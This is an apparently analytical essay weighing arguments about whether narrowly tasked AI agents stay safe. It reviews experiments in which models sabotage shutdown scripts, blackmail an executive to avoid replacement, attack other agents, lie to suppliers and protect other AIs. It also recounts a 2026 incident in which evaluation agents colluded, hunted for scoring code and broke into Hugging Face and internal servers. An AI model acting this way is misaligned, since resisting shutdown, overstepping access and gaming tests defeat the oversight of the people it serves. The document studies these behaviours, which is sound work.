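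Drexler accepts that services can be unsafe. He describes a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might crash a power grid to make a financial bet pay off. He also accepts that advanced services would make general agents easier to build, and that someone will probably build them unless others prevent it.

Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He agrees that services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a general superhuman system. For example, a system might learn from court documents to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding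 the law as people do.

Ngo doubts that all work divides neatly into separate tasks. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, which he revised as he wrote. He cannot see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. If many services need the same abilities, it may also be more efficient to put those abilities in one system. A person would still be just as much an agent if each lobe of their brain were called a service.

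He also worries about whatever coordinates the services. A system that assigns work to thousands of others and carries out complicated plans to the end would need broad knowledge and a long time horizon. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The company might then give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous, but he expects leaders to keep control of strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options to choose from.

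### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier proposed a simpler way to keep AI systems limited. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He called such a system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that even a very advanced AI system could work as a tool, and would be much safer that way.

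Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will make it hard to keep AIs as tools that advise while people decide and act. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and a car that drives them there is better than directions. Human approval also takes time. If it takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. In chess contests between teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of their human members' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

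This argument is strongest where speed is valuable and success is easy to measure. Drexler accepts it for missile defence and financial trading, but says leaders usually have time to think about strategy. He may be right about a decision a government makes once a year, but a company makes thousands of smaller decisions a day, and checking them all would cost a lot even if none were urgent.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can also do nothing when action does not help, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool. But choosing training examples is a very limited kind of action, and trading programs can work without human approval while facing strict limits on what they may do. Language models acquired most of their knowledge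 by predicting a fixed body of text, which fits Karnofsky's view better than Branwen's.

A tool might also advise its owner to let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for achieving a goal will use the owner's resources well, and the AI system itself may be one of the most useful of those resources. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything, but it would become an agent only if the owner followed the recommendation.

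Drexler reassessed his model in 2023, after GPT-4 came out. He thought its general picture fitted the facts quite well, though he had not expected anything like language models. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised tasks, but a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a general system would be needlessly complicated. He also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though they still did not need to. A language model could pursue a bounded task or propose a plan for world conquest, depending on its prompt.

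### How companies sell and use agents in 2026

The agents that companies sell in 2026 combine features of both models. The same language model can repair software, research a market and fill in a spreadsheet, so Ngo was right that shared abilities would favour general systems. But a customer usually gives the agent one job at a time, and it stops when it has finished or needs help. Drexler was therefore right that much of the demand would be for bounded tasks.

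*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The figures end in January, so they may understate how long agents run now.

Users also gave the agent more discretion as they got used to it. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its runs compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when something went wrong. This works well if they notice the problem before the agent does something they can't undo.

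*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies try to make AI systems act more like agents because it makes business sense and users want it. It also says that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. The products companies sell support the claim about business. The claim about training is harder to establish, because an agent that works for longer may just have been given a longer task.

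A task can also grow without any change in the model. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair one fault in its software. The company saves more money if the agent also decides which faults to repair, and still more if it keeps the software working without further instructions. Each change looks like a small improvement, but the last one gives the agent a task with no end. Some users already give agents this kind of task. OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, can connect a language model to its user's messages and files, and prompt it at regular intervals to look for work.

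The computing power needed to run an agent costs money, however, so customers have a reason to limit time and spending and to prefer agents that stop when the job is done. These limits have the same effect as a price on each check, and they will weaken if computing gets cheaper and customers do not tighten them. They also restrict only how much work an agent does, so an agent can still delete the wrong database while staying well within its budget.

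## How AI agents behave with narrow tasks, broad tasks and no task

Since 2025, several groups have tested how language-model agents behave when given a narrow task, a broad task or no task. An agent that deletes the wrong database may simply have made a mistake, but people are more likely to suspect that it has a goal of its own if it disables the program that is about to switch it off.

Suppose an agent has to sort a hundred photographs, and a script will switch it off after the fiftieth. The agent deletes the script and sorts the rest. This could have at least four explanations:

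- Instrumental goal: the agent is trying to get the photographs sorted, and works out that it can't do this once it is off.
- Literal obedience: the agent gives the order to sort a hundred photographs more weight than anything the instructions say about the script.
- Imitation of human text: the agent acts as a character in its place would act in human writing, where machines that learn of their own shutdown often resist.
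- Habit learned from reward: training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks despite errors and obstacles, so it now removes obstacles without considering what they are for.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the set-up. If the script ran after the hundredth photograph, an agent that only wanted to finish sorting would have no reason to interfere with it. If the instructions clearly put the shutdown first, an obedient agent would stop at fifty, but one acting from habit might continue. Describing the same events in dull technical language should weaken imitation. Comparing copies of the model from before and after reward training could reveal a learned habit. More than one explanation may be true, since obedience can supply a goal and reward training can teach an agent to reason about how to achieve it.

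### Agents with nothing to do

If an agent with no task gathered resources or tried to keep itself running, this would suggest a more general drive. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) looked for such behaviour in six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all released in 2025. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. After each response, the program restarted the agent with a record of its earlier messages and thoughts. The agent could save notes and write to a human operator, but it could not run code. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

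In seven of the 18 runs, including all six by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents gave themselves projects. In four others, they experimented on themselves, for instance by trying to predict their own next action. In the remaining seven, including all three by Claude Opus 4.1, they wrote philosophy about their own nature. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended.

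One o3 agent invented an algorithm based on ant colonies and wrote a program to test it, but had no way to run the program. The agent could have asked the operator for the ability to run code, an extra resource that would have helped, but instead it checked the program by reasoning through it and found four faults.

This is encouraging, but the test put little pressure on the agents. Nobody threatened them with shutdown, there was almost nothing for them to acquire, and they ran for only ten cycles. The instructions were also not entirely neutral, because they described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration". The o3 agent set itself the objective of building a knowledge base through continuous exploration, so it was partly just following its instructions.

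Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for the agents' behaviour is their training on human text. The philosophical runs resemble much human writing about machine minds. But the companies presumably train on similar text, so text alone doesn't easily explain why o3 always started a project and Opus never did. Szeider suspects that training gave the OpenAI models a strong bias towards completing tasks, which could be a habit learned from reward. Repeating the test on versions of the models saved before reward training would help show whether it is. An instrumental goal is the weakest explanation, because the agents sought nothing beyond what they already had.

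### A simulated world in which agents can die

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where they died if they ran out of energy. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and reaching an energy source added 50. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions included these rules but no directive to survive.

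In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The averages and spreads that Masumori and Ikegami report are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

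An instrumental goal doesn't explain the attacks well, because the agents had no further goal that survival would serve. No instruction told them to attack, either. Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned to reason about survival from human text, which contains a lot of such reasoning. The instructions also used the words "die" and "kill" and asked for the agent's thoughts and feelings, which could prompt a survival story. Using milder words for attacking made little difference, but the setup still included energy and death.

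Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The sentence changed none of the rules, so it should not have affected an agent that was only working out how to get more energy. The drop in attacks fits imitation, though an agent with a real survival drive might also attack less if it learned that the deaths were only part of a game. A better test would call energy "credit" and death "the end of the session". If the attacks stopped, the story was probably producing them, but if they continued, a habit of collecting points would be another possible explanation.

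In another experiment, agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, nearly all the models complied every time. When the instructions warned that the agent would have to cross poison and would soon die, compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put self-preservation before their task. But even the models that always complied got only about half as far north as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. An agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure may therefore refuse because crossing the poison wouldn't complete the task. To show that an agent values its life more than the task, the experiment would need to use poison that kills the agent just after it delivers the treasure.

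### Switching off an agent in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments on narrow tasks come from Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Its agents worked through a short series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the agent down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade counted an agent as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

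*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs in the initial experiments. When Palisade then explicitly told the models to allow themselves to be shut down, three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes resisted. Resistance varied considerably with the wording and position of the instructions.

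Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions in Palisade's set-up were unclear, so they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in that set-up. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers told it that complying with the shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small, one-week replication of this work and leaves open whether higher stakes or more pressure to finish could bring the resistance back.

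Google DeepMind's result is good evidence that Gemini was not protecting itself for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as an instrumental goal. A reply on the forum page *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* points out that preventing a shutdown to finish a task is the kind of unwanted but useful step that instrumental convergence predicts. The worry is that more capable systems will notice many more such steps.

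An agent may keep itself running only because its current instructions require it, or because it has learned to do so whatever its task. Gemini's behaviour fits the first, narrower kind of self-preservation. But the agent's only known goal in these experiments comes from its instructions, so changing the instructions also changes the goal. The resistance should therefore stop whether the agent was following instructions literally or resisting shutdown as a means to its goal. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could use further training to give a model a goal, then simply instruct it to accept shutdown. A purely obedient model would accept, but one that cared about its trained goal might not.

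Unclear instructions can't fully explain why models resisted shutdown. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade also told models to accept shutdown even if they had not finished, and to put this before "literally any other instruction". Most models resisted less often, but Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before a user's messages. Developers usually train models to give the system prompt more authority, so obedient models should have been more likely to allow shutdown in that case. A habit of getting past obstacles would explain both results better, but nobody has traced Grok 4's behaviour to particular rewards in its training.

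*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. It also argues that most of Palisade's results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Palisade's experiments support the claim about current systems, but a model avoiding a shutdown script so that it can finish its sums is much weaker evidence for the claim about future ones.

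### Protecting another agent

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which newer models could prevent another AI agent's shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other agent. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing any task.

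By contrast, a Google DeepMind team found in tests that models almost never schemed or committed sabotage to preserve themselves unless the prompt emphasised their goal. Such language almost never appears in the prompts businesses use. Emphasis on a goal may therefore explain much of the self-preservation seen in tests, but it can't explain why Gemini 3 Flash protected another agent when its prompt had no such emphasis.

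Obedience is a poor explanation too, unless the model misunderstood its job. Imitation seems more plausible, because people often write about loyalty to friends and colleagues. The model could also have learned a habit of cooperation from training with other agents. Researchers could vary how friendly the other agent had been and how useful it was to the model's task. A model with an instrumental goal would protect a useful agent even if it had been hostile, whereas a model that imitated human loyalty would protect a friendly agent even if it was no use.

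### Adding and removing a goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested the effect of goals more directly, using 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The model's assigned goal, promoting American industrial competitiveness, conflicted with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

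When the researchers removed the conflict of goals and the threat of replacement, most of the models behaved well every time. When they kept the threat but said the replacement would pursue the same goal, models still resorted to blackmail. In a related scenario, a conflict of goals without a threat of replacement was enough to make models leak confidential documents.

An instrumental goal explains the blackmail when the replacement would pursue something else, but not when it would do the same work equally well. In that case the model could be imitating fiction, because an affair, a deadline and incriminating emails are typical of thrillers. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it were only playing a part, it should have blackmailed at least as often when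 it wrote that it was being tested. A habit of behaving well in tests would explain this difference, but not why the model blackmailed at all. Replacing the affair with something dull, such as an error in the executive's expenses, would show how much the plot affected the rate of blackmail.

### Running a business

A commercial goal is broader than a maths quiz and has no obvious end point. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had models run a vending-machine business for months of simulated time. The agents ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee of two dollars. Even the best models sometimes lost track of deliveries and never recovered. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the fee continued, the agent tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. It was so confused that its behaviour is weak evidence about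 its goals, but it clearly had no steady drive to stay in business.

Later models were more competent and more ruthless. Andon Labs told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance after a year. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model, partly by lying to suppliers, withholding refunds it had promised and agreeing prices with competitors.

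Making money is not evidence of instrumental convergence here, because it was the task. The lies were a means to it, but an instruction to do "whatever it takes" is close to a request for them, so literal obedience is the simplest explanation. The experiment needs a version with the same profit goal in which the instructions also say that the owner wants an honest business. If the model still lied, it would be more likely that it had a habit of maximising the measured result. If the model were imitating a shopkeeper, its conduct would depend on the sort of shopkeeper the instructions described.

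### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from one program by using one specified weakness. The agents were told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access, but many of them worked together to attack Hugging Face.

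The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

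Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's makers estimate that the specified weakness cannot be used to attack some 30 to 40% of the target programs, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

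Most of the agents had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they had read about the test and believed the scoring program would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and METR infers that they did so mainly to find out how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so this effort could not have improved their scores.

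The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data before the company locked them out on July 13. Agents then gained full control of a research cluster in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI noticed on July 19 and later paused part of its training of new models. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests.

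METR had AI agents classify the recorded reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring program or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
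| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are approximate. METR did not check the classifications in detail, and it warns that the AI agents it used for analysis made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whatever they were reading. About 7% of the records contained actions that the agents had faked, although the only faked actions METR found were small tests.

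The case for an instrumental goal is stronger here than in any of the staged experiments. Agents with bounded tasks sought information, credentials and computing resources because these might help them pass. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This is much like what Bostrom predicts, except that the agents showed little concern for self-preservation. Some ran experiments to help others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Several of them believed they had already spoiled their own scores and so had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own task would have had no reason to volunteer.

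Literal obedience can't explain how the attack began, because the agents were breaking their instructions and often noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. It may help to explain how the attack spread, because a quarter of the agents in METR's sample were acting on assignments from other agents. In a case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission. Researchers could test this by leaving the same information on a message board without any orders and counting how many agents still joined in.

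The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", which sounds like science fiction. Imitation of human text might explain some of their enthusiasm, but it hardly explains days of technical work aimed at a scoring program. If imitation did contribute to the enthusiasm, agents that found the same information in a plain table, without enthusiastic messages from other agents, should have been less inclined to take part.

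OpenAI offers direct evidence of a habit learned from reward. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. The agents were also inconsistent about what they refused to do. While the group was breaking into a company, one agent refused to let another send a polite email to the owner of a dataset, on the grounds that this would be social engineering. This inconsistency looks more like the result of a collection of learned habits than of a single consistent goal.

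But if cheating were only a habit, we would expect agents to cheat on easy tasks as well. Of the discussed tasks, 93% had not been solved by any model, which suggests that agents mostly turned to the group when honest work failed, as an agent trying to pass would do. Reward could have taught the model to want a passing score and also made certain ways of getting one habitual. To test this, OpenAI would have to retrain a copy of the model without rewarding the cheating, then give it and the original the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks. METR's investigation did not cover the behaviour's origins in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address the causes.

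The setting also mattered. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This is evidence against a fixed drive that operates in every setting, and it fits Drexler's view that such behaviour depends on conditions developers can change. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

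The ExploitGym tasks covered a limited subject and had a clear endpoint, but an agent given an impossible task could never reach it. Some agents had large enough budgets to run for days, and OpenAI says the agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the incident. The company now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. OpenAI could learn more about the models' motives by varying that reward. If an agent gave up only when stopping scored as well as capturing the flag, it would seem to care mostly about the score. An agent trying to do what the people instructing it wanted would report an impossible task even if the report earned no reward.

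## How a system without broad goals of its own can have large effects

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so by leaving their assigned tasks. The third premise of the limiting argument is that a system has a large impact only if it leaves its tasks like this. If the premise is wrong, a system could change the world enormously by doing exactly what people asked, and developers could not conclude from its small goals alone that its effects would be small.

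### Capability and power

The best support for the premise comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who doubt that capability changes much by itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. They distinguish intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains in its account of their essay that people today have far more power than their distant ancestors, despite being nearly identical to them genetically. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

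"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a discovery to its social effects into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using them, and then organisations, laws and customs change to suit them. Each stage depends on lessons from the later ones, many of which come only from real use. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have taken some two decades because their makers had to test them on real roads. A sepsis detection tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

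Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Use then rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the mode automatically. This supports their distinction, but it also suggests that a small change to a product can remove some barriers to use very quickly.

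Grace reaches a similar view, attributing most human power to shared knowledge and institutions. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. Grace infers that we should not expect an AI system slightly cleverer than a person to outdo a hundred thousand people at making weapons. Grace also argues that someone twice as clever as everyone else would only get a larger share of the technology anyone can buy, not technology twice as good.

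She thinks AI systems will probably absorb written knowledge and coordinate better than people do, so her argument applies less well to a very large number of them working together. But she doubts that their work would make them powerful, because people gain influence by selling their labour, whereas an AI system's earnings would probably go to its owner. This is a good reason to think that a system won't grow rich by doing its job, but the job could still have large effects. If a system found a cheap way to make a deadly virus, for example, the discovery would be about as dangerous whoever was paid for it.

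### More activity than results

Figures from 2026 are fairly consistent with slow change. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from companies with annual revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, about the same share as the year before. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June. Respondents were judging their own employers, and the share reporting an effect on profit could stay nearly the same even if gains grew at firms that already had some.

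Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase correspondingly. At the upper figure, each unit of coding activity yields less than half as many releases as before. This is probably because programmers still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

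*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the evidence on the speed of change mixed. People have taken up AI unusually quickly, which suggests that barriers to adoption are weak. But AI has had no visible effect on the whole economy. This could mean that integration is slow, or that firms are still reorganising and will see the gains later.

Slow effects can still be large. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects over several decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them by oliviahelens, adds that AI's impacts could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not much like earlier technologies.

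The comparison with electricity counts against the third premise. Electricity has no goals, so it has never acted beyond its task, yet it transformed factories, homes and cities as people used it for their own purposes.

### Other people's purposes

An AI system can serve a broad purpose by doing one bounded job after another for somebody who has that purpose. Suppose a government wants to suppress all opposition and has a system read every message sent in the country. The system labels each message as critical or harmless, which takes less than a second and completes the task for that message. It can do this without having any opinion about the government. Without the system, the government would have to employ a huge number of people to read the messages, and some of them might refuse or warn their friends.

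AI research is a less sinister example. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Later that month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work too. Claude had earlier been a chatbot whose code snippets people copied into their editors, but by May it was writing over 80% of the company's merged code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

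The companies reported all these figures themselves and benefit from looking advanced, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. The study of software releases also suggests that the amount of code is a poor guide to results. But even a much lower share would count against the third premise if the research turned out to matter, because the systems were doing tasks that people had given them.

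AI systems that do research can also have large effects because their work may produce another AI system. Anthropic warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. A model whose only goal is to finish today's experiment could help produce a successor with open-ended goals, and so have an enormous impact while doing only its assigned task.

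These effects are just as large even if, as a defender of the premise could argue, people cause them and AI is only their instrument. That argument may be right about who is responsible. Those who care mainly about keeping control could still defend a narrower premise, that a system causes large changes nobody wanted only if it acts beyond its task. Accidents with much simpler programs are evidence against that premise.

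### The Morris worm and the flash crash

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another over the internet. He meant it to reveal weaknesses in security without taking up much computing time. Before installing itself on a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there, and normally it stopped if it found one. Morris feared that administrators would protect their machines by making them always signal that a copy was running, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven.

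Morris had badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would query computers that were already infected. An infected computer queried seventy times in an hour would gain about ten extra copies, each of which used processing time and tried to spread further. The usual estimate, which is very rough, is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Many became too slow to use. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The US appeals court that upheld his conviction put the estimated cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

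The worm had no plan for the internet and did not seek power, but it is an imperfect counterexample because Morris gave it a task with wide reach and no stopping point. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with a task that had a definite end. According to the report by the two US market regulators, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

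High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program's rule tied its sales to trading volume, so this activity made it sell faster. If traders pass the same contracts around and volume rises from 100,000 to 200,000 a minute, a program with this rule sells 18,000 contracts instead of 9,000, even though nobody new wants to own them.

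Share indices that were already down more than 4% that day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by more than 60% from those shortly before, some at a penny or less. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The regulators' account is not complete, since the London trader Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to placing orders he intended to cancel, including on that day. But the selling program stayed within its instructions throughout. A more capable program might have detected that it was driving down the price, but it would have had no reason to slow down unless its task included the price.

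The five-second pause supports Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation of circuit breakers and similar controls that don't depend on a system's goals. Slow adoption offers much less protection. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. The same is true of a fault that spreads through computers or markets that people already depend on.

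### Gradual disempowerment

Large effects can also build up from many small changes, each of which seems sensible to the people who make it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future this way, even if AI capabilities don't jump suddenly and AI systems don't coordinate to seize power.

Their argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures provide much of what people want. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need human labour and thought to function, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers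 and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because her own work is useful to somebody else.

If AI systems do most of the work, most people will have little wage income to spend. A state will also have less reason to listen to its citizens if its revenue comes from taxing AI companies instead of citizens' labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change, because firms that insist on close human supervision will lose business to firms that don't. Workers may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes replacing them even more attractive. The companies that grow rich can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement.

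People could lose influence while growing richer. If people originally controlled all spending, and the economy then grew tenfold while human incomes only doubled, they would control a fifth of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

None of this requires any AI system to have a broad goal. Drexler's bounded services would be enough if they cost less than human labor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the product of many agents rather than of a single agent or defining event. It concludes that much of managing the risk would concern how society integrates AI and whether people's needs are met.

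One objection is that somebody will own the AI systems. If labour's share of American income fell from 60% to 10%, the other 90% would still go to shareholders, landlords and governments, all of which are people or answer to people. That would be a harmful concentration of power, but humanity as a whole would not have lost it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour may be too fast and complicated for its owners to oversee, and that some systems may effectively own themselves. The answer is reasonable, but it means the argument depends on owners losing control as well as on wages falling. Owners who could still sell a company or switch off its systems would have a good deal of control.

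Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to work in the opposite direction. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, so a growing share of human work will consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that control will remain primarily with people and organisations.

Which side is right may depend on how reliable the systems become. Suppose a mistake costs a company $10,000, and it costs $50 to have a person check a decision and catch any mistake. Checking is worthwhile if the system errs more than once in 200 decisions. If it errs once in 1,000, each check saves only $10 on average, and a company that keeps checking loses money compared with rivals that stop. Market forces could therefore favour supervision now but discourage it as the systems become more reliable. The company would also ignore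 harm to outsiders unless the law made it pay. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that regulation should strengthen human control, so their prediction is partly a recommendation.

Human approval may provide little control. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems can effectively make decisions even when people formally keep the final say, because the systems determine which choices people see. For example, if software rejects three hundred job applicants and passes on three, the manager chooses only among those three.

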